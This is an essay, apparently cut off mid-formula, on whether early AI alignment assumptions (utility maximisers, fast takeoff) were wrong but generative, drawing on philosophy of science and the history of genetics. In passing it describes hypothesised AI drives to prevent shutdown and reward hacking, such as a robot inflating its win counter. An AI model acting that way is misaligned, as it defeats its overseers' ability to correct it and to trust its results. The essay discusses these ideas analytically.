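# The value of wrong but generative ideas in early AI alignment research

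## The early assumptions of alignment research and the question they raise

AI alignment research tries to ensure that artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The field took shape in the 2000s, before anyone had built the kind of system that concerned its founders, so they worked from assumptions about what such a system would be like. Two assumptions mattered most. The first was that an advanced AI would be an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and acts to maximize the expected number. The second was that AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within hours to weeks, inside a single project. Researchers took many of their questions, much of their vocabulary and some of their methods from these assumptions. They now disagree about how much of either is true, and therefore about how useful the ideas were and whether anyone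 should keep using them.

The underlying worry is older than the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory works as instructed, but the instruction left out what the owner cared about, which was selling the bottles. Wiener added that when a machine works faster than people can follow, they may find out too late that they should have turned it off.

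Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword into work on AI safety, work on AI ethics and a small mixed group. On their account, safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look to the institutions and data behind the system and ask whose values the objective represents. The two groups seldom write together. About 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined people on the same side, though the exact share must depend somewhat on the keywords chosen. The two pictures belong to the safety side, which Roytburg and Miller trace to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

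### Studying a system that does not exist

Scientists ordinarily test a model by checking its predictions. Engineers can often manage with less, since they can build something, watch it fail and fix it. In the 2000s, alignment researchers could do neither with machines of general human-level ability, because none existed. They could study existing programs instead, but the findings would carry over only if those programs resembled the future systems in relevant ways, which researchers could not check. Some also feared that the first serious failure of a very powerful system would leave no chance to fix it, which would rule out trial and error even after such a system existed.

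One way around the difficulty was to argue about any sufficiently capable system, however it was built. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He argued that such systems would all come under the same pressures, whether they ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. This approach is attractive when nobody knows what the design will be, but a claim about what every design tends towards is hard to test by looking at any one design. Anybody who wants to apply the claim to a particular machine also has to show that the machine has gone far enough in that direction.

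In the blog post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) doubted that any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a sudden jump in AI ability, and settled for qualitative predictions. A commenter objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions could not justify saying that the process might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that working out exactly where an asteroid will go is harder than estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The reply is fair, but it depends on some estimate of the gap, and in 2008 nobody had a self-improving AI on which to base one.

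### Utility, reward and language models

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Omohundro introduced the idea with a robot that can play both chess and checkers, and so needs some way to weigh one against the other. Because an action can usually lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a cautious move brings a win with probability 0.3, a draw with 0.6 and a loss with 0.1. The expected utility of the move is:

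0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6

A bold move with even chances of winning and losing has an average utility of 0.5. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest average utility, so here it plays the cautious move. The idea comes from economics, and *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) treats expected-utility maximisation as a perspective that economics and AI research share.

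Reward is easy to confuse with utility. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, the training process produces a number called reward after the system acts, then makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Reward is a signal inside the training set-up, whereas a utility function can be about anything in the world. Omohundro's chess robot shows why this matters. The robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the count directly without playing chess, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is to actually win games.

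A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word fragment. Developers usually train it further, partly with reward, to answer questions and carry out tasks. No one writes a utility function over states of the world into it at any stage.

### From Good to the first language models

The idea of a runaway improvement in machine intelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Gizmodo reports that he attached a condition,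 often left out of retellings, that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its builders act against them. A chess robot can't play chess once somebody has switched it off, so it will rate any action that lets this happen very low and will act to prevent it. More energy, matter and computing time also help with nearly any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine clever enough to work out what people really meant would not necessarily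 do it.

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI would improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects those posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Bostrom (2014) joined the two lines of thought in *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, and he took the fast and moderate cases seriously. The practical task was then to set up the first self-improving machine so that people would survive the explosion. These ideas formed a frame, a set of assumptions and concepts that defines the problem, the questions to ask and what would count as an answer. In this frame, the problem is the goal of one machine, and an answer has to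 work before the machine starts to improve itself. According to Roytburg and Miller, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda two years later. Its five headings included reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the task) and the supervision of systems too capable for people to check unaided.

Few of these authors had pictured the systems that came next. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which got their range of abilities from training ever larger networks on ever more text. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had instead thought that computing hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right might bring a sudden jump in progress, and that the real takeoff would come once an AI could rewrite the standard textbook on AI. Hanson had thought more about uploading human brains.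 Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, which probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was.

Some early guesses came close to what was later built. In 1965, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In 2008, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post suspected that the code of a working AI would be fairly small, while the mind itself would consist of a huge number of learned coefficients and connections, which the AI might understand little better than people understand their own brains. The commenter concluded that an AI would gain only a limited amount by rewriting its own code. The comment is a fair description of a neural network, though it doesn't mention learning from text.

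### The two pictures in their authors' terms

Omohundro based the first picture on a theorem from economics. He took it to mean that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function, because otherwise it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. He allowed that the first AI systems might have goals buried in some complicated algorithm, but he expected learning and self-improvement to eventually lead almost every sufficiently powerful system to the same architecture, with an explicit, protected utility function. A language model without an explicit utility function therefore does not refute him, but it raises the question of whether anything is pushing such models toward that architecture, and how strongly.

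The second picture depends on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Yudkowsky thought the decisive case was an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures, so that each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. He argued that such a loop "should either peter out rapidly", when improvements stop yielding further improvements, "or else go FOOM", his word for an explosion of ability. He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, but held that the core of his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls the scenario as people commonly described it a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a "brain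 in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months.

The two pictures are logically independent. AI could improve gradually over decades and still end up maximising expected utility, and a system that maximises nothing in particular could still make a sudden leap. But the two are far more frightening together, because a sudden leap would leave nobody time to correct a slightly wrong goal, and a system that maximises expected utility would guard its goal against correction. Each picture also combines several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

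### Three questions about an early idea

People who argue over the two pictures tend to answer three questions at once: whether it was reasonable to work on the idea at the time, whether the work yielded anything of value, and whether researchers should still use the idea now. Each question needs different evidence. Whether the work was reasonable depends on what anyone could have known then and what else they could have worked on, so later discoveries cannot settle it. Later discoveries do matter a great deal to whether researchers should still use the idea. Whether the work yielded anything of value is a historical question, and it is hard to answer because it requires guessing what would have happened without the idea. An idea is generative if it led to questions, tools or results that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

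A theory can be suggestive about something it doesn't accurately describe, and Wiener's 1960 article contains an example. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a theory of games whose ideal player weighs every possible line of play. Wiener wrote that this theory is complete for tic-tac-toe. Checkers has too many positions for anyone to follow every line to its end, and he saw no reason to think that perfect play would even be the best policy against an opponent with ordinary limits. The checkers programs of the day instead scored moves by rough weights for things like the number of pieces and their mobility, took the move with the highest score, and adjusted the weights from the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of learning this way, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener called the von Neumann theory "suggestive" about such machines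 but denied that it described them.

Working on the theory was reasonable in 1944, when there were no checkers programs to observe and the theory gave exact results for small games. It also produced a great deal, including the treatment of expected utility that Omohundro later drew on. But by 1960 it was the wrong account of how a checkers program picks its moves, and an engineer who insisted on it would have tried to search the whole game, which was far too large.

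## What it means for an idea to be wrong, and to be generative

The von Neumann theory of games, which suits tic-tac-toe but not checkers, is mildly wrong. It is true within a narrower range than its admirers might have hoped, and anyone who knows the range can still use it. Other wrong ideas contain much less that is usable, so it helps to ask how an idea is wrong before asking what it is worth.

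### Ways of being wrong

Scientists often use simplifications that they know to be false. To explain the pressure of a gas, physicists treat its molecules as points that have no size and exert no force on one another. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, points out that scientists go on using this model even when a more realistic one is available. Physicists already know that molecules have a size and exert forces on one another, so a critic has to show that the model is too crude for the job, as it is for a gas about to turn into liquid.

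It is different when people believe a hypothesis and the evidence goes against it. Rice and Khalifa, in *Thank You for Misunderstanding!*, retell how the physicist Lord Kelvin argued from the way the Earth cools that it was between 20 and 100 million years old. He took this as an objection to Darwin, who thought that evolution had needed hundreds of millions of years. Kelvin meant his figure literally, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He had assumed that it was rigid and uniform, and he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

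A conclusion can be true even when a premise behind it is false. Rice and Khalifa borrow an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, in which a television viewer hears that the President is speaking in Utah and concludes that he is missing that day's NATO talks in Brussels. The speaker's platform is just over the border in Nevada, but the conclusion is still true, because a President in Nevada isn't in Brussels either. Until someone finds a true premise to replace the false one, though, the chance that a conclusion is true anyway is a poor reason to believe it.

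A forecast can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Suppose a surveyor warns that a clifftop house will fall into the sea within ten years, and it falls after thirty. The surveyor was right that the cliff was retreating but wrong about how fast. The warning was good advice for anyone deciding where to build a school, but an owner who moved out at once gave up thirty years in the house. The surveyor's defenders must also limit how much delay they will excuse, because otherwise a house that is still standing could never count against the forecast.

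Which of these descriptions fits an idea depends partly on what its users claimed. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to become an expected-utility maximiser, so evidence about real systems can gradually support or undermine his claim. A researcher who uses the same maximiser today as a deliberate simplification is making a different claim, and has to show that the simplification is good enough for a particular purpose. It is easy to slip from the first claim to the second when the evidence goes against the first.

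### How a false model can help

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, thinks that a model's falsity is often what makes it useful for finding a better one. He distinguishes seven ways in which a model can be false. Some of the examples here are his.

| How the model is false | Example | Wimsatt's view of its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| It holds only locally, and people apply it more widely | The full theory of games, applied to checkers | Sometimes useful |
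| It is an idealisation whose conditions never occur in nature | Planets as points with mass | Among the most useful |
| It leaves out a cause | A family tree of species without natural selection | Among the most useful |
| It leaves out a cause, and this distorts how the remaining factors relate | A correlation between two things with an unnoticed common cause | Sometimes useful |
| It is wrong-headed, and many of the things in it do not exist | Light as a wave in the ether | Little use |
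| It fits the data without any claim about what produces them | A trend line extended into the future | Rarely useful |
| It does not fit the data, and nobody knows more than that | An unexplained failed prediction | Little use |

In Wimsatt's view, an error is useful when scientists can trace it to a particular part of the model, because they can then replace that part and keep the rest. Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can do this. According to the Quine-Duhem thesis, an experiment tests a theory only as a whole, so a failed prediction never shows which assumption is at fault. Wimsatt calls this a mythology and points to car mechanics and electrical engineers, who find the faulty part every day. The comparison works for models that scientists can test piece by piece, but it helps less with early alignment research, where nobody could test the parts of the argument separately.

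Many of the twelve uses that Wimsatt lists for false models involve a comparison. A biologist who wants to know what natural selection does can first work out what would happen without it, and use that as a baseline. The palaeontologist David Raup and his colleagues generated artificial family trees in which chance alone decided when a species split or died out. These trees resembled real ones in many respects. A mismatch would have been a sign that something other than chance was at work, but Wimsatt warns that the resemblance doesn't rule out selection altogether, since selection could still explain why each particular species died out.

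A false model can also serve as a template. Scientists subtract what it accounts for and examine the remainder, which they might otherwise never have noticed. They use the remainder to work out what to add, and so build a series of better models from the first. They don't always add the right thing. According to Wimsatt, when a model fails because of something in the system's surroundings, modellers who explain the system by its parts tend to make the parts more realistic instead.

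### The first gene maps

Wimsatt's main example comes from fruit fly genetics. When a female fly makes egg cells, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and sometimes swap matching segments, which is called a crossover. Two genes on the same chromosome usually pass to the offspring together, but a crossover between them separates them. The recombination rate is the proportion of egg cells in which the two genes are separated. T. H. Morgan, at Columbia University, suggested that genes further apart would separate more often. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate working under Morgan, used this idea to map six genes on a single chromosome, and published the map in 1913 in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*.

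Sturtevant's method relied on adding rates. If gene B lies between genes A and C, the rate for A and B plus the rate for B and C should equal the rate for A and C. *Genetic Map Functions*, in the *Encyclopedia of Biostatistics*, says that treating the rate as a distance is quite satisfactory up to about 0.05. For larger rates, the rate for A and C is always less than the sum, and the gap widens with distance.

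Sturtevant attributed the gap to double crossovers. If the chromosomes swap segments twice between A and C, the second crossover puts A and C back together, and a geneticist who follows only those two genes counts no crossovers. In general, two genes end up separated only when the number of crossovers between them is odd.

In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out how large the gap should be. His map distance d is the average number of crossovers between two genes, so distances add up by definition. If crossovers occur independently of one another, the probability of exactly k crossovers is e^(−d) × d^k / k!. Adding the probabilities for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on gives the recombination rate:

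r = ½(1 − e^(−2d))

Suppose A and B are 0.1 apart, and B and C are another 0.1 apart. Each of these pairs has a recombination rate of ½(1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 0.0906. A and C are 0.2 apart, so the formula gives them a rate of ½(1 − e^(−0.4)), or about 0.165. This is about 0.016 less than the 0.181 you would get by adding the two smaller rates.

An egg cell with one crossover between A and B and another between B and C adds one to the count for each inner pair and nothing to the count for A and C. The shortfall is therefore twice the frequency of these double crossovers, which must occur in about eight egg cells in a thousand. This agrees with the assumption that the two crossovers are independent, since 0.0906 × 0.0906 is 0.0082. In a teaching example from Wageningen University's *Genetic mapping functions*, the inner rates are 0.07 and 0.10. Adding them gives 0.17 for the outer pair, and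 correcting for double crossovers gives 0.156, compared with a counted rate of 0.15.

Geneticists could also observe double crossovers directly by following a third gene between the other two. In *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, Morgan and Bridges (1916) put them at no more than about 10 per cent of cases for the whole length of the X chromosome.

Haldane's formula is also false, because it treats crossovers as independent and they are not. In 1913 Sturtevant had already found fewer double crossovers than he expected, and suggested that one crossover prevents another close by, an effect called interference. Because the formula leaves out interference, it is a good template for measuring the effect. Suppose the flies in the first example had shown a rate of 0.175 for A and C. Only about three egg cells in a thousand would then have had crossovers in both intervals, compared with the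 eight expected if crossovers were independent. Wimsatt makes a similar comparison with Hermann Muller's data from real flies. Muller's rates begin to fall noticeably short of the map distance at about 23 map units (one unit corresponds to a recombination rate of one per cent), whereas Haldane's curve does so at about 5. Wimsatt takes the difference, about 18 units, as a rough estimate of how far interference reaches.

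The geneticist W. E. Castle distrusted the whole scheme, and in 1919 he tried to stay closer to the data by making the distance between genes proportional to their recombination rate. The resulting distances didn't fit on a straight line, so he built a three-dimensional model out of wire. When Muller applied Castle's rules to his own data, they predicted a recombination rate of 49.3 per cent between the two outermost genes, but the rate observed in flies was 41.6 per cent. Haldane's model was also false, but it was much easier to learn from. He had derived his formula from an imaginary chromosome of unlimited flexibility, so its failures suggested studying how stiff real chromosomes are. The bends in Castle's wire didn't suggest anything specific to study. In the 1930s, geneticists could finally check the map against visible bands on giant chromosomes, and they found that the order of the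 genes was right but the spacing was uneven.

### Do the false parts carry any understanding?

Geneticists were still using Haldane's formula widely nearly 80 years later, according to the *Encyclopedia of Biostatistics*, although its assumption of independence has rarely fitted the data. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such things felicitous falsehoods. Frigg and Nguyen report in *Mirrors Without Warnings* that she defines a felicitous falsehood as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". That function is mainly to help people understand a subject.

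One of Elgin's examples is the Hardy-Weinberg model of heredity. Suppose a gene comes in two variants, A and a, with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4. In an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration, the next generation will be 36 per cent AA (0.6 × 0.6), 48 per cent Aa (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 16 per cent aa (0.4 × 0.4). Elgin denies that the model is even an approximation, since no population is nearly infinite. But assuming infinite size removes the effects of chance, and biologists can study the effect of, say, migration by comparing a real population with these figures.

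Other philosophers reply that only the true parts provide understanding. Potochnik reviews several versions of this reply. Khalifa holds that people understand something by believing an approximately true explanation of it, and that false assumptions only help them reach that explanation. Strevens holds that an idealisation shows which factors make no difference. On his view, a physicist who leaves out the forces between molecules truthfully conveys that these forces hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas.

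Frigg and Nguyen think that problems arise when people read models literally. Chicago and London may be 40 centimetres apart on a world map, but nobody calls the map false, because its scale converts 40 centimetres into about 4,000 miles. A car's wing mirror makes the traffic behind look further away than it is, so manufacturers often engrave a warning on the glass. Frigg and Nguyen argue that a scientific model also needs a key, a rule for translating its features into claims about the world. With the right key, those claims can be true even though the model looks nothing like the thing it represents.

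Potochnik argues that a model's misrepresentations themselves contribute to understanding. Biologists explain cooperation with models in which strategies spread in proportion to their success, and many leave out the genetics even when they could include it. Adding the genetics would make the explanation more accurate for one species, but it would hide a pattern found in both bacteria and governments. She also says that each side of the debate now grants much of what the other asserts. Both agree that idealisations are valuable and that some requirement of accuracy must remain.

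For judging a research idea, it matters less which side is right than whether researchers know where the idea departs from the truth. Someone who argues from an ideal utility maximiser to a real AI system needs to know which features of the maximiser to expect in the system. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) argue in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* that a theory can be wrong in most of its predictions and still be the right one for a particular purpose, just as a bread knife is the right tool for cutting bread even if a Swiss Army knife does more things. That seems correct, but when the purpose is to predict how a dangerous machine will behave, a theory that predicts badly is the wrong one to use.

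### Learning from someone else's mistake

People who use the Hardy-Weinberg model know that it is false, but Kelvin believed his figure. Rice and Khalifa ask how a mistake like Kelvin's can have any value. They argue that a misunderstanding has some value if at least one other person comes to understand something through a reliable process of correcting it.

They describe three ways to do this. Other scientists can treat the mistaken explanation as a mere possibility, which widens the range of explanations they consider. They can also work out what would follow if it were true, or look for evidence that would distinguish it from rival explanations. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, showed in 1895 that without the assumption of a rigid, uniform Earth, Kelvin's estimate of the planet's age could be too low by a factor of 100, which would allow an age of billions of years.

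Rice and Khalifa's account also covers less respectable mistakes. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from twelve cases, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could lead to autism. Before the journal retracted the paper over falsified data, epidemiologists ran large studies to answer frightened parents, and scientists learned more about the safety of vaccines. Hardly anybody would call the paper a good thing, but Rice and Khalifa claim only that such a mistake has some value, even if it does far more harm than good. The studies also took up researchers and money that could have gone into finding out what does cause autism.

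An idea does not count as generative merely because it attracts money or people to a field. The businessman Roger Babson blamed gravity for his sister's drowning, and in 1948 he set up the Gravity Research Foundation, which has since paid for good research on planetary motion and other subjects. His misunderstanding helped cause that research, but it contributed only money, which could as easily have come from someone who understood gravity. An alarming idea can likewise bring money and recruits to a field, and some of the recruits will do good work that doesn't draw on the idea's content.

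### When an idea counts as generative

To find out whether an idea was generative, a historian has to compare when researchers reached each result with when, if ever, they would have reached it if nobody had proposed the idea. If the dates are the same, the idea deserves no credit for the result, however often people mention the two together.

Kelvin's mistake passes this test in the case of Perry's calculation, which was a reply to Kelvin and would hardly exist without him. It may not pass in the case of dating rocks by radioactive decay, which Rice and Khalifa also count among the responses to Kelvin. Physicists discovered radioactivity for reasons that had nothing to do with the age of the Earth, and someone would probably have used it to date rocks before long.

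Haldane's formula gets less credit than its usefulness might suggest. Sturtevant inferred interference six years before Haldane published, and according to Wimsatt, Morgan's group never used the formula in the dispute with Castle. The group needed only a rough idea of how often double crossovers should occur, which it already had.

A third case from the same period looks more favourable to the wrong idea. In 1917 Richard Goldschmidt proposed that genes leave the chromosome to do their work and then return to their places, where specific forces hold them. Occasionally, he thought, two versions of a gene return to each other's places. If so, an exchange at one gene should not affect exchanges at its neighbours. Sturtevant replied that neighbouring genes tend to cross over together, as they should if chromosomes swap whole segments. Wimsatt thinks that nobody had made this prediction before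 Goldschmidt's model appeared. Muller discussed the point in 1916, referring to "some geneticists", but Morgan's group had probably seen the model before publication. Goldschmidt may well deserve the credit, though it is hard to be sure even with one prediction, a handful of people and dated papers. Since the forces he proposed do not exist, the case suggests that Wimsatt is too dismissive of wrong-headed models. Carnot's work on heat engines and the miasma theory of disease suggest the same, because both had useful results.

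When judging an idea's effect on a whole field, it isn't clear what to imagine removing. If Yudkowsky had never written about an intelligence explosion, others could still have taken up the idea from Good's 1965 paper. If nobody had thought of it, so much else would have been different that it is hard to say when anything would have happened. The idea also affected who joined the field. Without it, some of the researchers would have done other work, and historians can't study the results of work that never happened. The people best placed to judge the idea's results often learned what counts as a good result from the framework it created, so they are likely to rate those results highly.

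A historian can partly substitute for the test by checking whether the argument for a result uses the idea or only mentions it in the introduction, and whether people who didn't share the idea reached the same result. Roytburg and Miller's finding that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write together helps with the second check, because it means two fairly separate groups worked on AI with different assumptions. If both reached the same result at about the same time, the safety researchers probably didn't need their assumptions to reach it. If only the safety researchers did, their assumptions may be the reason, or perhaps no one in AI ethics was interested in the question.

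## Working on an idea without believing it

Researchers have to choose which ideas to work on before anyone knows what will come of them, often when the evidence justifies neither belief nor rejection. In *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1977) argued that deciding to work on a theory is separate from deciding that it is true, and has its own standards. In his terms, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means judging it worth working on, whether by testing it, making it more precise or applying it to new problems.

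One of Nyrup's examples in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (2017) is John Dalton's theory that matter consists of atoms. Nyrup recounts that many nineteenth-century chemists worked on the theory but were reluctant to accept it, and that some regarded it only as a "useful ladder". The chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights and also set out the theory's difficulties, because he wanted to find out whether chemists should accept it.

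According to Nyrup, people who accept a theory are willing to rely on it when reasoning about something else. An engineer who accepts a theory of how steel fails will use it to design a bridge, whereas one who only pursues the theory will test it by breaking steel bars in a laboratory. A researcher can likewise study what would happen in a sudden takeoff without advising a government to expect one. Accepting and pursuing an idea are harder to distinguish when the idea is a warning. People sensibly insure their houses without believing there will be a fire, but they rely on an estimate of the risk, and that estimate needs some support too.

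### The economy of research

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of hypotheses as a matter of economy, because people can think of far more hypotheses than they could ever test, and each test uses time, energy and money that could have gone into another. The physicist Steven Weinberg described the same problem in 1992. He received about fifty preprints a week on particle physics and astrophysics, and could not have considered them all fairly even if he had done nothing else.

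Peirce compared a good hypothesis to a good question in twenty questions, one that narrows the possibilities whether the answer is yes or no. Since most hypotheses fail, he thought scientists should consider in advance what they would learn from the failure. Even an improbable hypothesis can deserve an early test if it takes little effort to refute.

Physicists sometimes keep testing an idea they no longer find plausible. During the late 1980s they looked for a "fifth force", about 1 per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the hypothesis as conclusively refuted, but some continued the experiments because they had already set up the equipment and the same measurements could reveal other departures from Newton's law of gravitation at short distances. They also hoped to improve their experimental techniques. Nyrup, who takes the case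 from the historian and philosopher Allan Franklin, concludes that a reason to pursue an idea need not be even a weak reason to believe it.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Laudan judged whether a research tradition, meaning a broad family of theories and methods, was worth pursuing by how fast it was solving problems. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves five more each year. In his view, scientists should accept the old one for now and pursue the new one.

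One difficulty with Laudan's test is that a theory's rate of progress depends on how many people are working on it. Physicists made rapid progress with general relativity for about a decade after 1915, but the subject then stagnated until the mid-1950s. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that if a high rate of progress were necessary, the theory would not have been worth pursuing during those decades. Progress may have slowed simply because most physicists were working on more fashionable topics. The example does not count against a weaker version of the test, on which a high rate is a good reason to pursue a theory but a low rate is no reason to stop.

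A theory's rate of solving problems also measures only its past success. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, borrows the philosopher Ernan McMullin's distinction between a theory's proven fertility and its untested potential. A new theory has only untested potential. In 2008 alignment researchers had solved hardly any problems, so Laudan's test would have given them little guidance.

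Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer instead judge an idea by how coherent it could become. Any accepted theory may run into a crisis, and they think scientists should have promising alternatives ready when it does. *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes a summary of their criteria: potential explanatory power, potential consistency, potential "inferential density" (roughly, how closely its claims support one another) and a programme for further work. Nyrup objects that this leaves out research that aims to show an idea is false. Such research can be very valuable if many people already rely on the idea.

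Nyrup's own models cover both aims. In the simplest one, a researcher ends up accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or staying undecided, and the hypothesis is either true or false, which gives six possible outcomes. Each outcome has a value, which is low for accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. The worth of pursuing the hypothesis is the average of these values, weighted by probability.

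Suppose a researcher who is undecided would gain 10 by rightly accepting a hypothesis and 6 by rightly rejecting it. If it is true, a test has only a 0.1 chance of settling the matter, and if it is false, a 0.8 chance. Ignoring the risk of misleading results, the expected gain for a hypothesis with probability p is:

p × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.8 × 6

The gain is 2.9 at p = 0.5 and about 4.4 at p = 0.1, so the less probable hypothesis is the better one to test. Peirce made this point about ideas that take little effort to refute.

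Nyrup hesitates to subtract costs from gains in knowledge, because it isn't clear that money and knowledge have a common measure. He would rather fix the budget and then ask which set of hypotheses makes the best use of it. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, instead define the worth of pursuing an idea as the expected gain in knowledge minus the expected practical cost, which can differ depending on whether researchers end up accepting the idea, rejecting it or failing to decide.

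Duerr and Fischer's "virtue-economic" account also weighs benefits against costs, but without a calculation. The benefits are the virtues that a theory may come to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. The costs are mostly mental effort, which is lower when an idea is simple or when researchers can borrow results from elsewhere. A competent and impartial judge weighs the benefits and costs. To keep the weights from being arbitrary, the judge compares them with past achievements that almost everyone admires and with general views about science, and adjusts all three until they fit together. Two careful judges may still disagree, which Duerr and Fischer think is appropriate.

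They also count by-products, results that keep their value if the idea fails, such as a better understanding of a calculation technique. The best case is research that is valuable whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

On this account, the expected-utility maximiser was easy to study because economists had already worked out much of the mathematics. It would have been just as easy to study if no AI system had ever come to resemble one, so that ease was a good reason to start work on the idea but no reason to believe it.

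DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, start from criticism instead. They treat research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and hold that critics have grounds for complaint when researchers breach them. For example, a critic might object that a project's methods could never answer its question. Duerr and Fischer reply that most projects have some faults, and that a list of obligations and prohibitions doesn't tell anyone how to choose between two faulty projects. This is a real gap for anyone dividing up a budget. Still, people can criticize a project without knowing the probabilities. Nobody in 2008 could say with much confidence how likely a sudden takeoff was, but anyone could ask its defenders what evidence would change their minds.

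### Can there be general criteria?

All these accounts rely on current knowledge to judge an idea that might overturn current knowledge. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, drawing on Paul Feyerabend, thinks they may fail for this reason. Galileo's research did not fit what people knew at the time, so a test of fit would have excluded it. Any other test could fail in the same way, because the research might show that the test was mistaken. If so, people can tell only in retrospect what was worth pursuing.

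Feyerabend had used a similar argument against Imre Lakatos, who distinguished progressing research programmes from degenerating ones. Feyerabend said that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so scientists never have to give it up. Lakatos partly conceded, and wrote that it is rational to play a risky game as long as the players are honest about the risk.

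Nyrup collects two replies. Alan Musgrave imagines a traveller who can choose between two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could block either in the next five minutes, but the traveller still has a good reason to take the usually clear road. Philip Quinn imagines a hunter who kills only half of the animals she shoots at. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a wounded tiger is very dangerous, so she should hunt rabbits, even if she is honest about the risk of hunting tigers.

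Both replies assume that people can predict something about how a line of research will go, and they often can. In the Turku post's example, nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but funders only need to know that the experiments have a good chance of finding out. According to the same post, Shaw accepts that people can predict the future of science with some success in certain contexts. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues add that they don't need strict rules or minimum criteria for pursuit, because their estimates are only provisional reasons that other considerations can outweigh.

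Shaw's challenge therefore works well against a fixed entry test but less well against a rough comparison. It is strongest when researchers use an idea to judge that same idea. For example, someone who already thinks alignment is about giving a single machine the right goal will find research on the goals of a single machine unusually promising.

People can also agree on the evidence but disagree about what to pursue. Lichtenstein argues that many scientific disputes that seem to be about which theory is doing better now are more directly about which will do better later, or which addresses more important questions. An idea can be worth pursuing because it raises a good question, even if nobody has made progress on answering it.

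### Scoring a long shot

A simple formula shows how an unlikely idea can be the better one to work on. Let p be the probability that the idea is true, V(true) the value of the work if it is, and V(by-products) the value of what remains if it isn't:

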